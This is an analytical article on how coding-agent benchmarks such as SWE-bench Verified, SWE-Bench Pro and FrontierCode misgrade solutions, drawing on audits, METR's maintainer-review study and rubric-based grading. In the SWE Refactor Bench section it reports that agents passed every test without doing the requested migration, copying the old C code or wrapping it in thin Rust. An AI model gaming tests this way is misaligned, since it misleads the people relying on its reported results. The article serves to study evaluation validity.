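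EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 (by the researchers' count) to 764. Across 26 models, pass@k fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on k. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, did no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the extended ones. Some of the benchmark's reference solutions were also wrong. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem et al., 2026) puts the total at 18 defects, affecting 11% of the problems.

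### Wrong repairs on SWE-bench

A grader can try hundreds of inputs on a small function, but SWE-bench relies on the tests developers wrote for one fix. One of its tasks, from the Python statistical charting library Seaborn, is to make `PolyFit`, which fits a curve to data points, handle missing values in x or y. The hidden test uses data with missing values in both. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the remaining lists had different lengths. It passed the test, but it fails when only x has a missing value.

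In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) caught this patch with tests written by GPT-4o. They ran the new tests on the gold patch and on agents' patches that had already passed, and two researchers reviewed every case where the results differed. The team found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed on these tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong.

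Faults in the grading software had let other wrong patches pass. SWE-bench reads test results from a text log, and its log reader sometimes read a comment, such as "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test. Correcting such faults revealed 79 wrongly passed patches in Verified. With both corrections, 11 entries on the Verified leaderboard, about a quarter of the total, changed rank.

These counts include only the errors that GPT-4o's tests and the corrected log reader revealed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, used two methods to check the 877 patches with which three agents had passed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench's grader runs only the test files that the developers edited as part of their fix, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something elsewhere. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the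 patches failed at least one that the gold patch passed, not counting tests of coding style. Removing these patches lowered the agents' resolve rates by an average of 4.5 points.

The researchers then built PatchDiff, which uses GPT-4o-mini to compare an agent's patch with the gold patch and write tests that pass with one and fail with the other. They ran each test 20 times with each patch to filter out unreliable results. PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the agents' patches behaved differently from the gold patch.

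### Why different behaviour is not always an error

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy. When a user turned off automatic evaluation and tried to create the point (1, 2), SymPy rejected it with the message that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The gold patch corrects the faulty check. The agent's patch skips the check whenever automatic evaluation is off, so SymPy now accepts the user's point but also accepts points with imaginary coordinates.

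One undecided case was a patch for Matplotlib, a plotting library. Users could not save certain figures because they contained a canvas, an object that Python cannot save. The agent's patch leaves the canvas out when saving and sets it to empty when loading, which is common practice. With the gold patch, the canvas is still accessible after loading. The issue's only requirement is that saving works, so it gives no basis for calling the agent's patch wrong.

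Even the four correct patches behaved differently from the gold patch. In two cases, the gold patch contained a change unrelated to the issue. In the other two, PatchDiff used inputs for which the program has no defined behaviour.

If the sample is representative, about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' resolve rates by an average of 6.4 points. This estimate treats every undecided patch as correct, so the true figure may be higher. It also rests largely on the judgment of one researcher, who discussed unclear cases with a colleague.

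Aleithan and colleagues had reported weak tests in SWE-bench a year earlier, in *SWE-Bench+* (2024), after classifying one tool's passing patches by hand. According to Siddeeq and colleagues, the tool's resolve rate fell substantially without the patches that had passed because of weak tests or because the issue revealed the solution. A later project, SWE-ABS, wrote tests to catch plausible but wrong patches. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, report that these tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, and that all 30 submissions changed rank. Some of those rejected patches may have been acceptable, given how many differences Wang and colleagues could not classify.

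### Passing every test without doing the work

A migration moves a program to another language, framework or platform without changing what it does. The original program passes every test of its behaviour, so an agent that returns it unchanged would get a full score.

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 migrations, such as rewriting a C library in Rust, with an average of more than 6,000 behavioural tests per migration. Of 520 runs, 118 passed every test, but a model used as a judge classified 30 of these as not having carried out the migration. Some agents had copied the C code into a new file, and others had written a thin layer of Rust that called the old C code.

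The figure of 30 is slightly harsh. Five of these runs translated a text-formatting library into Rust statement by statement, which kept C's manual memory management and lost the safety Rust was supposed to bring. Two human reviewers checked 156 runs and agreed with the judge on 140. The judge was stricter than the reviewers in 14 of the 16 disagreements.

That left 88 runs. For each one, six coding agents had an hour each to find a difference between the old program and the new one and prove it with a test that the old program passed and the new one failed. They succeeded for 60 of the runs. In one of those runs, an extra space in a request header caused the new server to treat an upload differently. Only 28 of the 118 runs with perfect test results passed both checks.

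Every difference counts as an error here because the task is to preserve behaviour exactly. This avoids the uncertainty over the Matplotlib patch but sets a stricter standard than many projects need. Some maintainers would accept a rewrite that differs only in how it handles one unusual space character.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

Developers' tests can also be too strict, because developers write them with one particular fix in mind. By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

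The engineers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests enforced implementation details. In 26, they checked functionality that the description didn't mention. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

The tests for the task pylint-4551, for example, enforce an implementation detail. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, comes with a program called pyreverse that draws class diagrams. A user asked for pyreverse to read type hints, so that a parameter written as `a: str = None` would appear in the diagram as a string. The developers put part of their fix in a new function called `get_annotation`, and one of their test files begins by importing it. That name doesn't appear in the issue, and an agent could read the hints correctly with a function called something else. But when the grader loads the test file, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an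 import error before running any of the file's tests, so the grader never checks the diagram.

The tests for sympy-18199 cover more than the task description. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. SymPy's developers fixed this in a pull request that also closed two other issues and made the function work when p is not prime. The task description contains only the report about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often added the missing solution correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

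At least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks (82 of 500) are faulty. The share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. But it is probably well below the 59.4% found among the audited tasks, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and faulty tests are one cause of such trouble.

A system that failed all 82 faulty tasks could score at most 83.6%, 2.7 points above the best score at the time. But faulty tasks can sometimes be solved. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which the company took as a sign of contamination.

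### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

An audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026. An automated filter first checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents with access to the repository investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised the result as about 30%.

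Some tests enforced unstated details, some descriptions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, and others contradicted the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites an OpenLibrary task whose description specified one space where the hidden test required two. These three faults cause correct solutions to fail. A fourth fault, tests that cover too little of the requested feature, lets incomplete solutions pass. The reviews disagreed most about this one. The engineers named it as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%.

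The count could be too high or too low. The engineers knew that a filter had already flagged every task they saw, which may have inclined them to find faults. But nobody looked further at the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects that OpenAI published its conclusions about Verified and Pro without saying which tasks were faulty. Other researchers therefore cannot check OpenAI's judgments or recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone.

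### How grading errors change a score

Let t be the share of tasks that a system really solves, α the share of wrong solutions that the grader accepts, and β the share of right solutions that it rejects. The score is then

observed rate = t(1 − β) + (1 − t)α

If an assistant solves a fraction t of tasks correctly, and the tests accept a fraction α of wrong solutions and reject a fraction β of right ones, its score is t(1 − β) + (1 − t)α. The first term counts right solutions that pass, and the second counts wrong solutions that pass. The sum equals α + t(1 − α − β), so each additional percentage point of tasks solved correctly adds only 1 − α − β points to the score.

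If α is 0.10 and β is 0.15, that factor is 0.75. A system that really solves 80% of the tasks scores 70%, and one that really solves 60% scores 55%, so the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 15. A system that really solves 40% also scores 40%. Weaker systems score too high and stronger ones too low, so false rejections matter more as models improve.

Siddeeq and colleagues measured how faulty tests affect real scores. They wrote a set of Python tasks, and a colleague who had not written them then tried to break each reference solution and its tests. After repairing the faults, the researchers regraded the same 1,890 stored programs. The repairs turned 83 passes into failures and 87 failures into passes. The average score barely moved, from 91.0% to 91.2%, but the gap between the best and worst models doubled from 11.9 to 23.7 points.

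The formula comes close to predicting this. If the new grades are correct, the old tests had accepted half of the wrong programs (83 of about 166) and rejected 5% of the right ones (87 of about 1,724). The factor is therefore 0.45, so a true gap of 23.7 points should have appeared as about 11 points.

The formula assumes that α and β are the same for every system, in which case the ranking doesn't change. In practice, the errors are concentrated in particular tasks and affect some systems more than others. A model that tends to choose the same function names as the developers has a lower β than one that writes equally good code with other names, so it may rank above a better model.

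### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

Systems can pass some of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks considered broken. If those tasks rejected every solution, no system could score much above 70%, but the best reported score is 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. Even if that system passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents and the researcher considered broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers considered broken.

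Tests that check too little explain part of this, because they make a task easier to pass. But the agents judged such tests to be the main problem in only about 30 tasks, and the engineers in about 69. Both numbers are too small to explain all of it, so the system must also have passed tasks whose tests or descriptions were unfair.

A test that enforces a detail missing from the task description doesn't reject every solution. A model may include the detail because it is the obvious choice or because the surrounding code suggests it. A model may also remember or look up the original fix, which contains every detail that the tests check. On SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu identified 117 tasks whose tests go beyond the description, and the 30 best public submissions still resolved an average of 31% of those tasks.

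The 80.3% score is therefore too high in some respects and too low in others. On the unfair tasks, it partly reflects how well a model guesses or recalls the developers' choices, which is construct-irrelevant variance if the benchmark is supposed to measure software engineering.

### What other audits found

Aggarwal and Hu, of Purdue University, looked only for tests that are too strict. They used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge, from each task's description and tests, whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models' answers were no. In one flagged task, a date-selection form in Django, a web framework, crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The description requires only that the form not crash. The test requires the form to return the text "0-0-0", so a fix that returned what the user had typed, as the form already did for other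 invalid dates, would fail.

The researchers checked the two judges on 206 tasks whose tests had already been classified as sound or overly strict, based on human review or agents' results. The judges flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. They then flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The error rate for Pro is less certain because the researchers had no Pro tasks they knew to be sound.

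They also tested the flags by running code. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests of the flagged Verified tasks wherever it also judged that the description left a detail open. The researchers then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the original tests for the repair, and 61% passed. More patches pass looser tests even if the original tests were fair, so the researchers also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Only 29% of the failed patches passed those loosened tests.

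The difference is good evidence that many patches had failed over unstated details, but it doesn't prove that all of them were correct. One loosened test for Pylint would accept any absolute path containing the word "pylint", including wrong ones. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the judges. The researchers calculate that each of the 30 best submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks if every newly passing patch counted, and they present this as an upper limit.

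The company Datacurve measured how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests misjudge solutions. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company drew 30 tasks at random from the benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and used a language model to judge whether each patch worked. The tests had accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the right ones. For Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%.

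Datacurve has an interest in this result, and its figures for Pro can't hold for every system. With a false rejection rate of 24%, a perfect system would score only 76%, less than the 80.3% that a real one achieved. The sample of 30 tasks may have been unrepresentative, the judge may have counted some wrong solutions as correct, or the leading systems may be better at meeting unstated requirements.

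The highest count comes from Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), of Scale AI and Reflection AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, they repaired or removed 480 of Pro's 731 tasks, or 66%. Scale AI publishes Pro, so it had little reason to exaggerate the faults, although it did have a revised version to promote. The 66% is not comparable with the other figures because 247 of the 480 tasks had problems in the grading software or environment, and some of these repairs only narrowed the set of tests that the grader ran. Another 141 tasks had tests that enforced unstated requirements, and 34 had tests that were too weak.

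| Auditor | What it examined | Result | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 59.4% faulty | Its models compete on the benchmark |
| OpenAI | 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro | 27.4% or 34.1% broken | Its models compete on the benchmark |
| Purdue University | 500 tasks in Verified, 731 in Pro | Tests too strict in 23% and 35% | No product in the comparison |
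| Datacurve | 30 tasks in Pro | 24% of right solutions rejected, 8.5% of wrong ones accepted | Makes the rival DeepSWE |
| Scale AI and Reflection AI | 731 tasks in Pro | 66% repaired or removed | Scale AI publishes Pro |

OpenAI had a stake in how Pro was judged. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on Pro in an index compiled by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. Still, auditors with different interests all found many faulty tasks in Pro. They may not have found the same ones, and nobody can check without OpenAI's task labels.

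*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) was a larger audit with a higher standard of proof. It examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used mainly for training. To claim that a task's tests rejected a correct solution, Claude and GPT models had to write an alternative fix and show that the tests rejected it. They did this for 1,091 tasks (48%), and both families of models agreed on 963 of them. Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative fix, but a model still has to judge whether that fix is correct.

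### Repairing the tests

Adding tests catches more wrong solutions, but tests that treat the gold patch as the only right answer also reject correct ones. If Wang and colleagues had added every test that revealed a difference from the gold patch, those tests would have failed the 4 correct patches in their sample and the 51 they could not judge. Human review prevents some of these false rejections, but it costs far more than generating the tests, which cost Yu and colleagues an average of $1.60 per task.

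Benchmark makers can check for weak tests by counting how many mutants of the reference solution the tests catch. The complete tests in *CodeAssay* caught 82.6% of 4,008 mutants, and the hidden tests used for grading caught 74.8%. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test could catch them all. This check also doesn't detect overly strict tests. A test that requires the exact wording of the reference solution's error message will catch any mutant that changes the wording, which raises the catch rate but makes the benchmark less fair.

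Tests that check only a program's visible behaviour, as Epoch AI says DeepSWE's handwritten graders do, would have avoided the import error in pylint-4551. They would not have helped with the Django form, because "0-0-0" is also visible behaviour. Of the 117 Verified tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, 78 had tests that checked visible behaviour but accepted only one of several valid results.

Benchmark makers can look for both errors by grading patches whose quality they already know. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) required the grader for each of 100 tasks to give full marks to the reference solution and none to the untouched repository. Nearly half the tasks also come with alternative, lazy and adversarial patches that the grader must classify correctly. These checks test the grader directly, but only on the kinds of solution that the task's author thought of.

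Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* adapts the tests to each solution instead of using fixed tests. Experts write a recipe for each check, and an agent uses it to write behavioural tests that suit the submitted code. The task description can then be as short as a real request, because the solution doesn't have to match the names used in a fixed test. However, two systems may get different tests for the same task, and a mistake by the testing agent becomes a grading error.

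Dan and colleagues added the missing information to the instructions rather than loosen strict tests. In one task from Vuls, a program that scans for security flaws, agents had reported an application as "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the hidden test required "Sample". The researchers added an instruction to remove the extension. To check such repairs, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch implemented the new instructions, and the researchers kept the repair only if the result passed the hidden tests. They discarded a task if stating the missing detail would have given away the solution.

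After these repairs, Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. The leading systems now score so close together that the full benchmark can hardly rank them, although a subset of 51 hard tasks separates them from weaker systems. The longer instructions are less like what developers usually type. The SWE-Gym audit also added missing requirements to task descriptions, but only 184 of its 588 attempted repairs stated the requirement without leaking the solution and then passed a repeat audit.

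Most of these projects use language models to find faults, and those models make mistakes. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study called Task Verification Bench, which found that an auditor can flag a faulty task without identifying its actual fault. Counting such flags as successes inflated auditors' detection rate for known faults by up to 54 percentage points. In the final round of work on SWE-Bench Pro V2, engineers rejected the flags on 45 of 200 tasks.

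Models audit benchmarks better when they attempt the tasks as well as read them. Dan and colleagues had one agent compare each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch. They also had four combinations of model and scaffold attempt every task, then had a model examine the failures. The second method flagged 39 tasks that the first had missed, because some faults become visible only when a capable system writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. A benchmark that passed an audit may therefore need another when newer models become available.

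## Would the people responsible for the code accept it?

A project's maintainers might refuse a change that passes every hidden test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and reported in March 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. Some of the rejected changes did not work properly, and others worked but were poorly written, which the tests don't check. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so it is better evidence that test scores overstate usefulness than of what current assistants can do.

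### METR's study of maintainers

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Together they reviewed 296 code changes written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all run in the same scaffold. The three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the models' pass rates on those 95 were close to their rates on all 500.

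The maintainers saw each patch as a pull request on GitHub, in a private copy of the repository as it stood at the time of the original issue. They accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR mixed in 47 of the human-written gold patches and did not tell the maintainers who had written each one. In its main analysis, METR counted any patch that failed the hidden tests as refused.

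METR made the review more lenient by removing leftover debugging files from the agents' changes and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. However, the maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks, so they had to rely on METR's statement that a change passed its tests.

The maintainers accepted just 68% of the human changes, although every one of them had gone into the real project. METR therefore treated 68%, not 100%, as the standard for the models:

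adjusted acceptance = share accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted acceptance is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. This means the same reviewers accept the model's changes half as often as those written by human developers. Test scores need no such adjustment because all the gold patches pass the tests.

The models' test scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. The average rates can be calculated from these two gaps. The adjustment divides the average acceptance rate, m, by 0.68, which narrows the gap by 10.7 points. So m / 0.68 − m = 10.7 points, and m is about 23%. The models therefore passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

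Dividing by 0.68 assumes that reviewers' strictness and inconsistency reduce acceptance of AI-written changes by the same proportion as human ones, which METR can't be sure of. A maintainer might have recognised a human change that was already in the project and approved it for that reason, in which case 68% is too high and the adjustment too small. The 68% is also based on only 47 human changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's published margins leave out this uncertainty, which alone would allow an adjusted gap of anywhere from about 16 to 30 points.

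The gap remains under a more generous standard. METR also counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard. The results barely differed, so fussiness over final details can't explain most of the gap. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, its larger gap could reflect either the project or the reviewer.

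### Why the maintainers refused working code

The maintainers sorted their refusals into three main kinds. Some changes failed to fix the problem in the issue, and some fixed it but broke other code. Both are false acceptances by the tests, like the Seaborn and SymPy patches that other researchers caught by adding tests. The third kind was poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards. More tests of behaviour would not catch this, because the program behaves correctly. This is a problem of underrepresentation, since the benchmark leaves out code quality.

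The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model, and a resolve rate would hide most of these differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4's changes were accepted little more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures were less serious, with poor code quality as the only objection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Claude models of its time.

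METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises after reading the reviewer's comments. Better instructions about a project's conventions might also have prevented many rejections. A company whose engineers review an agent's work and return it for revision could therefore use far more of it than METR's maintainers accepted, though this would take up the engineers' time.

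The evidence that the gap was growing is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap appeared to shrink.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers. Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short, so METR had to extrapolate for some models and warns against reading a trend into the figures. It is more confident that the tests overstate the time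 horizons.

### Why METR found so few false rejections

METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every change that failed the tests. If they would have accepted some, this assumption makes the gap look too large. METR had maintainers review 31 such changes, covering 27 issues, and found an acceptable change for only one issue. OpenAI, by contrast, found unfair tests in many of the hard tasks it audited.

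These results are compatible because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed. METR's 31 changes, which came from a pilot and a later check, were not a random sample either, but METR did not pick them for looking suspicious.

The two organisations also asked different questions. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could fail some correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged individual changes that had failed the tests. Such a change may have been wrong even if the test was unfair. It may also have fixed the bug but been written in a way no maintainer would accept, in which case the tests rejected a correct solution but METR would not have counted the rejection as an error.

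One false rejection in 27 issues is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%, so the sample is too small to establish that false rejections are rare. The models failed on about 42% of tasks. If maintainers would have accepted 10% of the changes that failed the tests, acceptance would rise by 4.2 points, or 6.2 after the adjustment, and the gap would fall from 24 points to about 18. Overly strict tests could therefore account for some of the gap, but they would have to be far more common than METR found to account for all of it.

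### Evidence from everyday development

METR had found an even wider gap in 2025, on larger tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source projects and passed the developers' tests on 38% of them. METR's own staff then reviewed the passing changes and found none ready to merge. The human solutions to those tasks averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study, and larger changes give reviewers more to object to. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the code, which may have made them harsher.

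Real repositories record what maintainers did, rather than what they say they would do. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an analysis of 456,000 pull requests that coding agents opened in 61,000 public repositories. Acceptance rates were between 35% and 64%, which Gorinova and colleagues contrast with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They work for Tessl, a company in the coding-agent business.

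The two percentages are only loosely comparable because they have different denominators. A benchmark counts every attempt, but a developer may discard an agent's bad attempts or send the work back several times before opening a pull request, which would raise the acceptance rate. Maintainers also close requests because a feature is unwanted or someone else has already fixed the bug, which would lower it. As METR's human-written changes show, 100% is the wrong standard. An acceptance rate of 64% might be close to what people achieve in the same repositories, or well below it.

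After accepting and merging a change, a team may still have to undo it because it caused a fault. Gorinova and colleagues regard acceptance, reversals and reports of failures in use as the evidence closest to the truth about an agent's work, but such evidence arrives days or weeks later and is often hard to trace to one change.

METR's 2025 trial measured usefulness more directly by timing experienced open-source developers as they worked on their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and they took 19% longer with it. The slowdown surprised METR and many others because the best agents at the time could resolve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks unaided. METR now thinks the gap between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers makes the result slightly less surprising. Code that passes the tests but isn't fit to merge still takes time to read and repair.

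The trial is too old to show how current assistants affect speed. METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, pointed towards a speed-up, although the margins of error included zero effect. Many developers had also held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI may have helped most on those tasks, so METR considered its estimate unreliable and probably too low.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tries to build maintainers' judgment into the grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. The repositories' maintainers wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's and come with the project's guidelines on testing and style, much as a new contributor would receive them.

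For each task, the maintainer also writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good solution. The grader checks them in several ways:

| What a maintainer wants to know | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | Runs hidden tests. For some tasks, a language model first adapts them to the names and wording in the solution |
| Does the rest of the project still work, and does the code meet its formatting rules? | Runs the project's own commands |
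| Do the agent's new tests detect the original fault? | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Does the change leave unrelated code alone? | Checks which files changed and by how much, sometimes with a language model's help |
| Is the code readable and in keeping with the project? | A language model compares the change with a written criterion |

The maintainer marks a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop the merge. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Suppose the blockers carry 70 points out of 100, readability 20 and the careful use of types 10. A solution that fails only on readability would score 80%. If it also failed a blocker by breaking an existing feature, it would score zero.

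One task, from a C++ project, requires the agent to add a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that prints warnings to standard error, and to use it for every warning in the code. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to standard error. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line would go to the file and the rest would still go to the screen. The maintainer had made using the function for every warning a blocker, so the solution failed.

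A maintainer would probably not reject a human contributor's work for this, but would leave a comment that the contributor could address in a few minutes. FrontierCode gives a change with such a fault zero, the same score as a change that doesn't work at all. Like METR's acceptance rate, its score therefore measures whether a first attempt is ready to merge, not how much work remains. That is more useful to a company that wants agents to work unsupervised than to one whose engineers review everything.

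In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version that covers more repositories, requires larger changes and has 43% more blockers.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost | Score on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
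| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |

The two leading models lost about 10 points each, and most of the others lost 20 or more. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. Either version would be little help to a buyer choosing between the top two models, which score within three points of each other on both. The scores also depend on the scaffold each model ran in, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition used different scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

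Some of the new criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if the description reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part nearby, a thorough agent finds and fixes both without being asked. This resembles the fault auditors found in SWE-Bench Pro, where hidden tests enforced unstated requirements. The difference is whether a competent contributor could have worked out the requirement. Nobody could infer from the pylint issue that a new function had to be named `get_annotation`, but an experienced developer would look for a second copy of a bug. Many cases lie in between, and for those the benchmark depends on the maintainer's view of what is obvious.

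FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than the one projects apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers found subtle faults in the merged code. Some of those human changes might therefore have failed the rubric. *Introducing FrontierCode* gives no score for human contributors, so readers can't make the adjustment that METR made with its 47 human changes. Claude Opus 5.5's 45.5% would be much closer to human performance if experienced contributors scored 60% on a first attempt than if they scored 95%.

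### Is an AI judge a valid substitute for a maintainer?

FrontierCode's scores depend partly on how well a language model judges code. Lu and colleagues report that each task's author tested the rubric by trying to pass with a lazy or dishonest solution, then trying to fail with a valid solution unlike the reference. The author also wrote four solutions of different quality to check whether the rubric gave them different scores, and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task.

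This is good evidence that the rubrics separate the solutions that the people who wrote them thought of. It doesn't show how often the AI judge and a maintainer would agree on a new solution, and Lu and colleagues report no figure for that. They report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but apply the figure to false acceptances in one place and to all grading errors in another. Cognition also sells a coding agent, and because it keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, outsiders can't easily check its claims.

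*SWE Refactor Bench* provides the closest measurement of agreement, 90% (140 of 156 runs), but its AI judge had to decide only whether an agent had carried out a migration. Readability and adherence to a project's conventions are harder to judge, so agreement on these could well be lower.

A figure of 90% can also be less impressive than it sounds. If 90% of solutions meet a criterion, a judge that approves everything will agree with people 90% of the time without catching a single fault. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

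κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the judge that approves everything, observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 0.90, so κ is 0. A judge that always agreed with people would have a κ of 1. Reports of how well an AI judge agrees with people should therefore also state how many solutions were good.

A single wrong verdict on a blocker can reduce a good solution's score to zero, so even small error rates matter. Suppose a rubric has 10 blockers and the grader wrongly fails a good solution on each one 3% of the time, independently. The solution then passes with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. With 14 blockers, the probability falls to 65%. The real effect is probably smaller for FrontierCode, because many of its blockers are ordinary tests or commands, which give consistent results. Still, a benchmark with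 more blockers needs a more accurate grader to avoid wrongly failing more good solutions.

Disagreement among people limits how accurate any judge can be. METR's maintainers asked for changes to about a third of the human work their projects had already merged. Standards may have risen since those merges, but it would be odd to expect an AI judge to match verdicts that maintainers themselves don't reproduce. Berndt and colleagues note that people with different goals may disagree about the quality of the same code even if they agree on what quality means in general. FrontierCode lets each project's maintainer decide. This makes the standard definite, but a high score then means that a model's code suits the tastes of those particular maintainers.

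Berndt and colleagues consider such rubrics a good starting point but say researchers still have to validate the scores as measures of code quality. They plan to study whether static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it, can supplement or replace AI judges. Static analysis gives the same answer every time, but a measure that works for Java classes may not suit a small change to a Python project.

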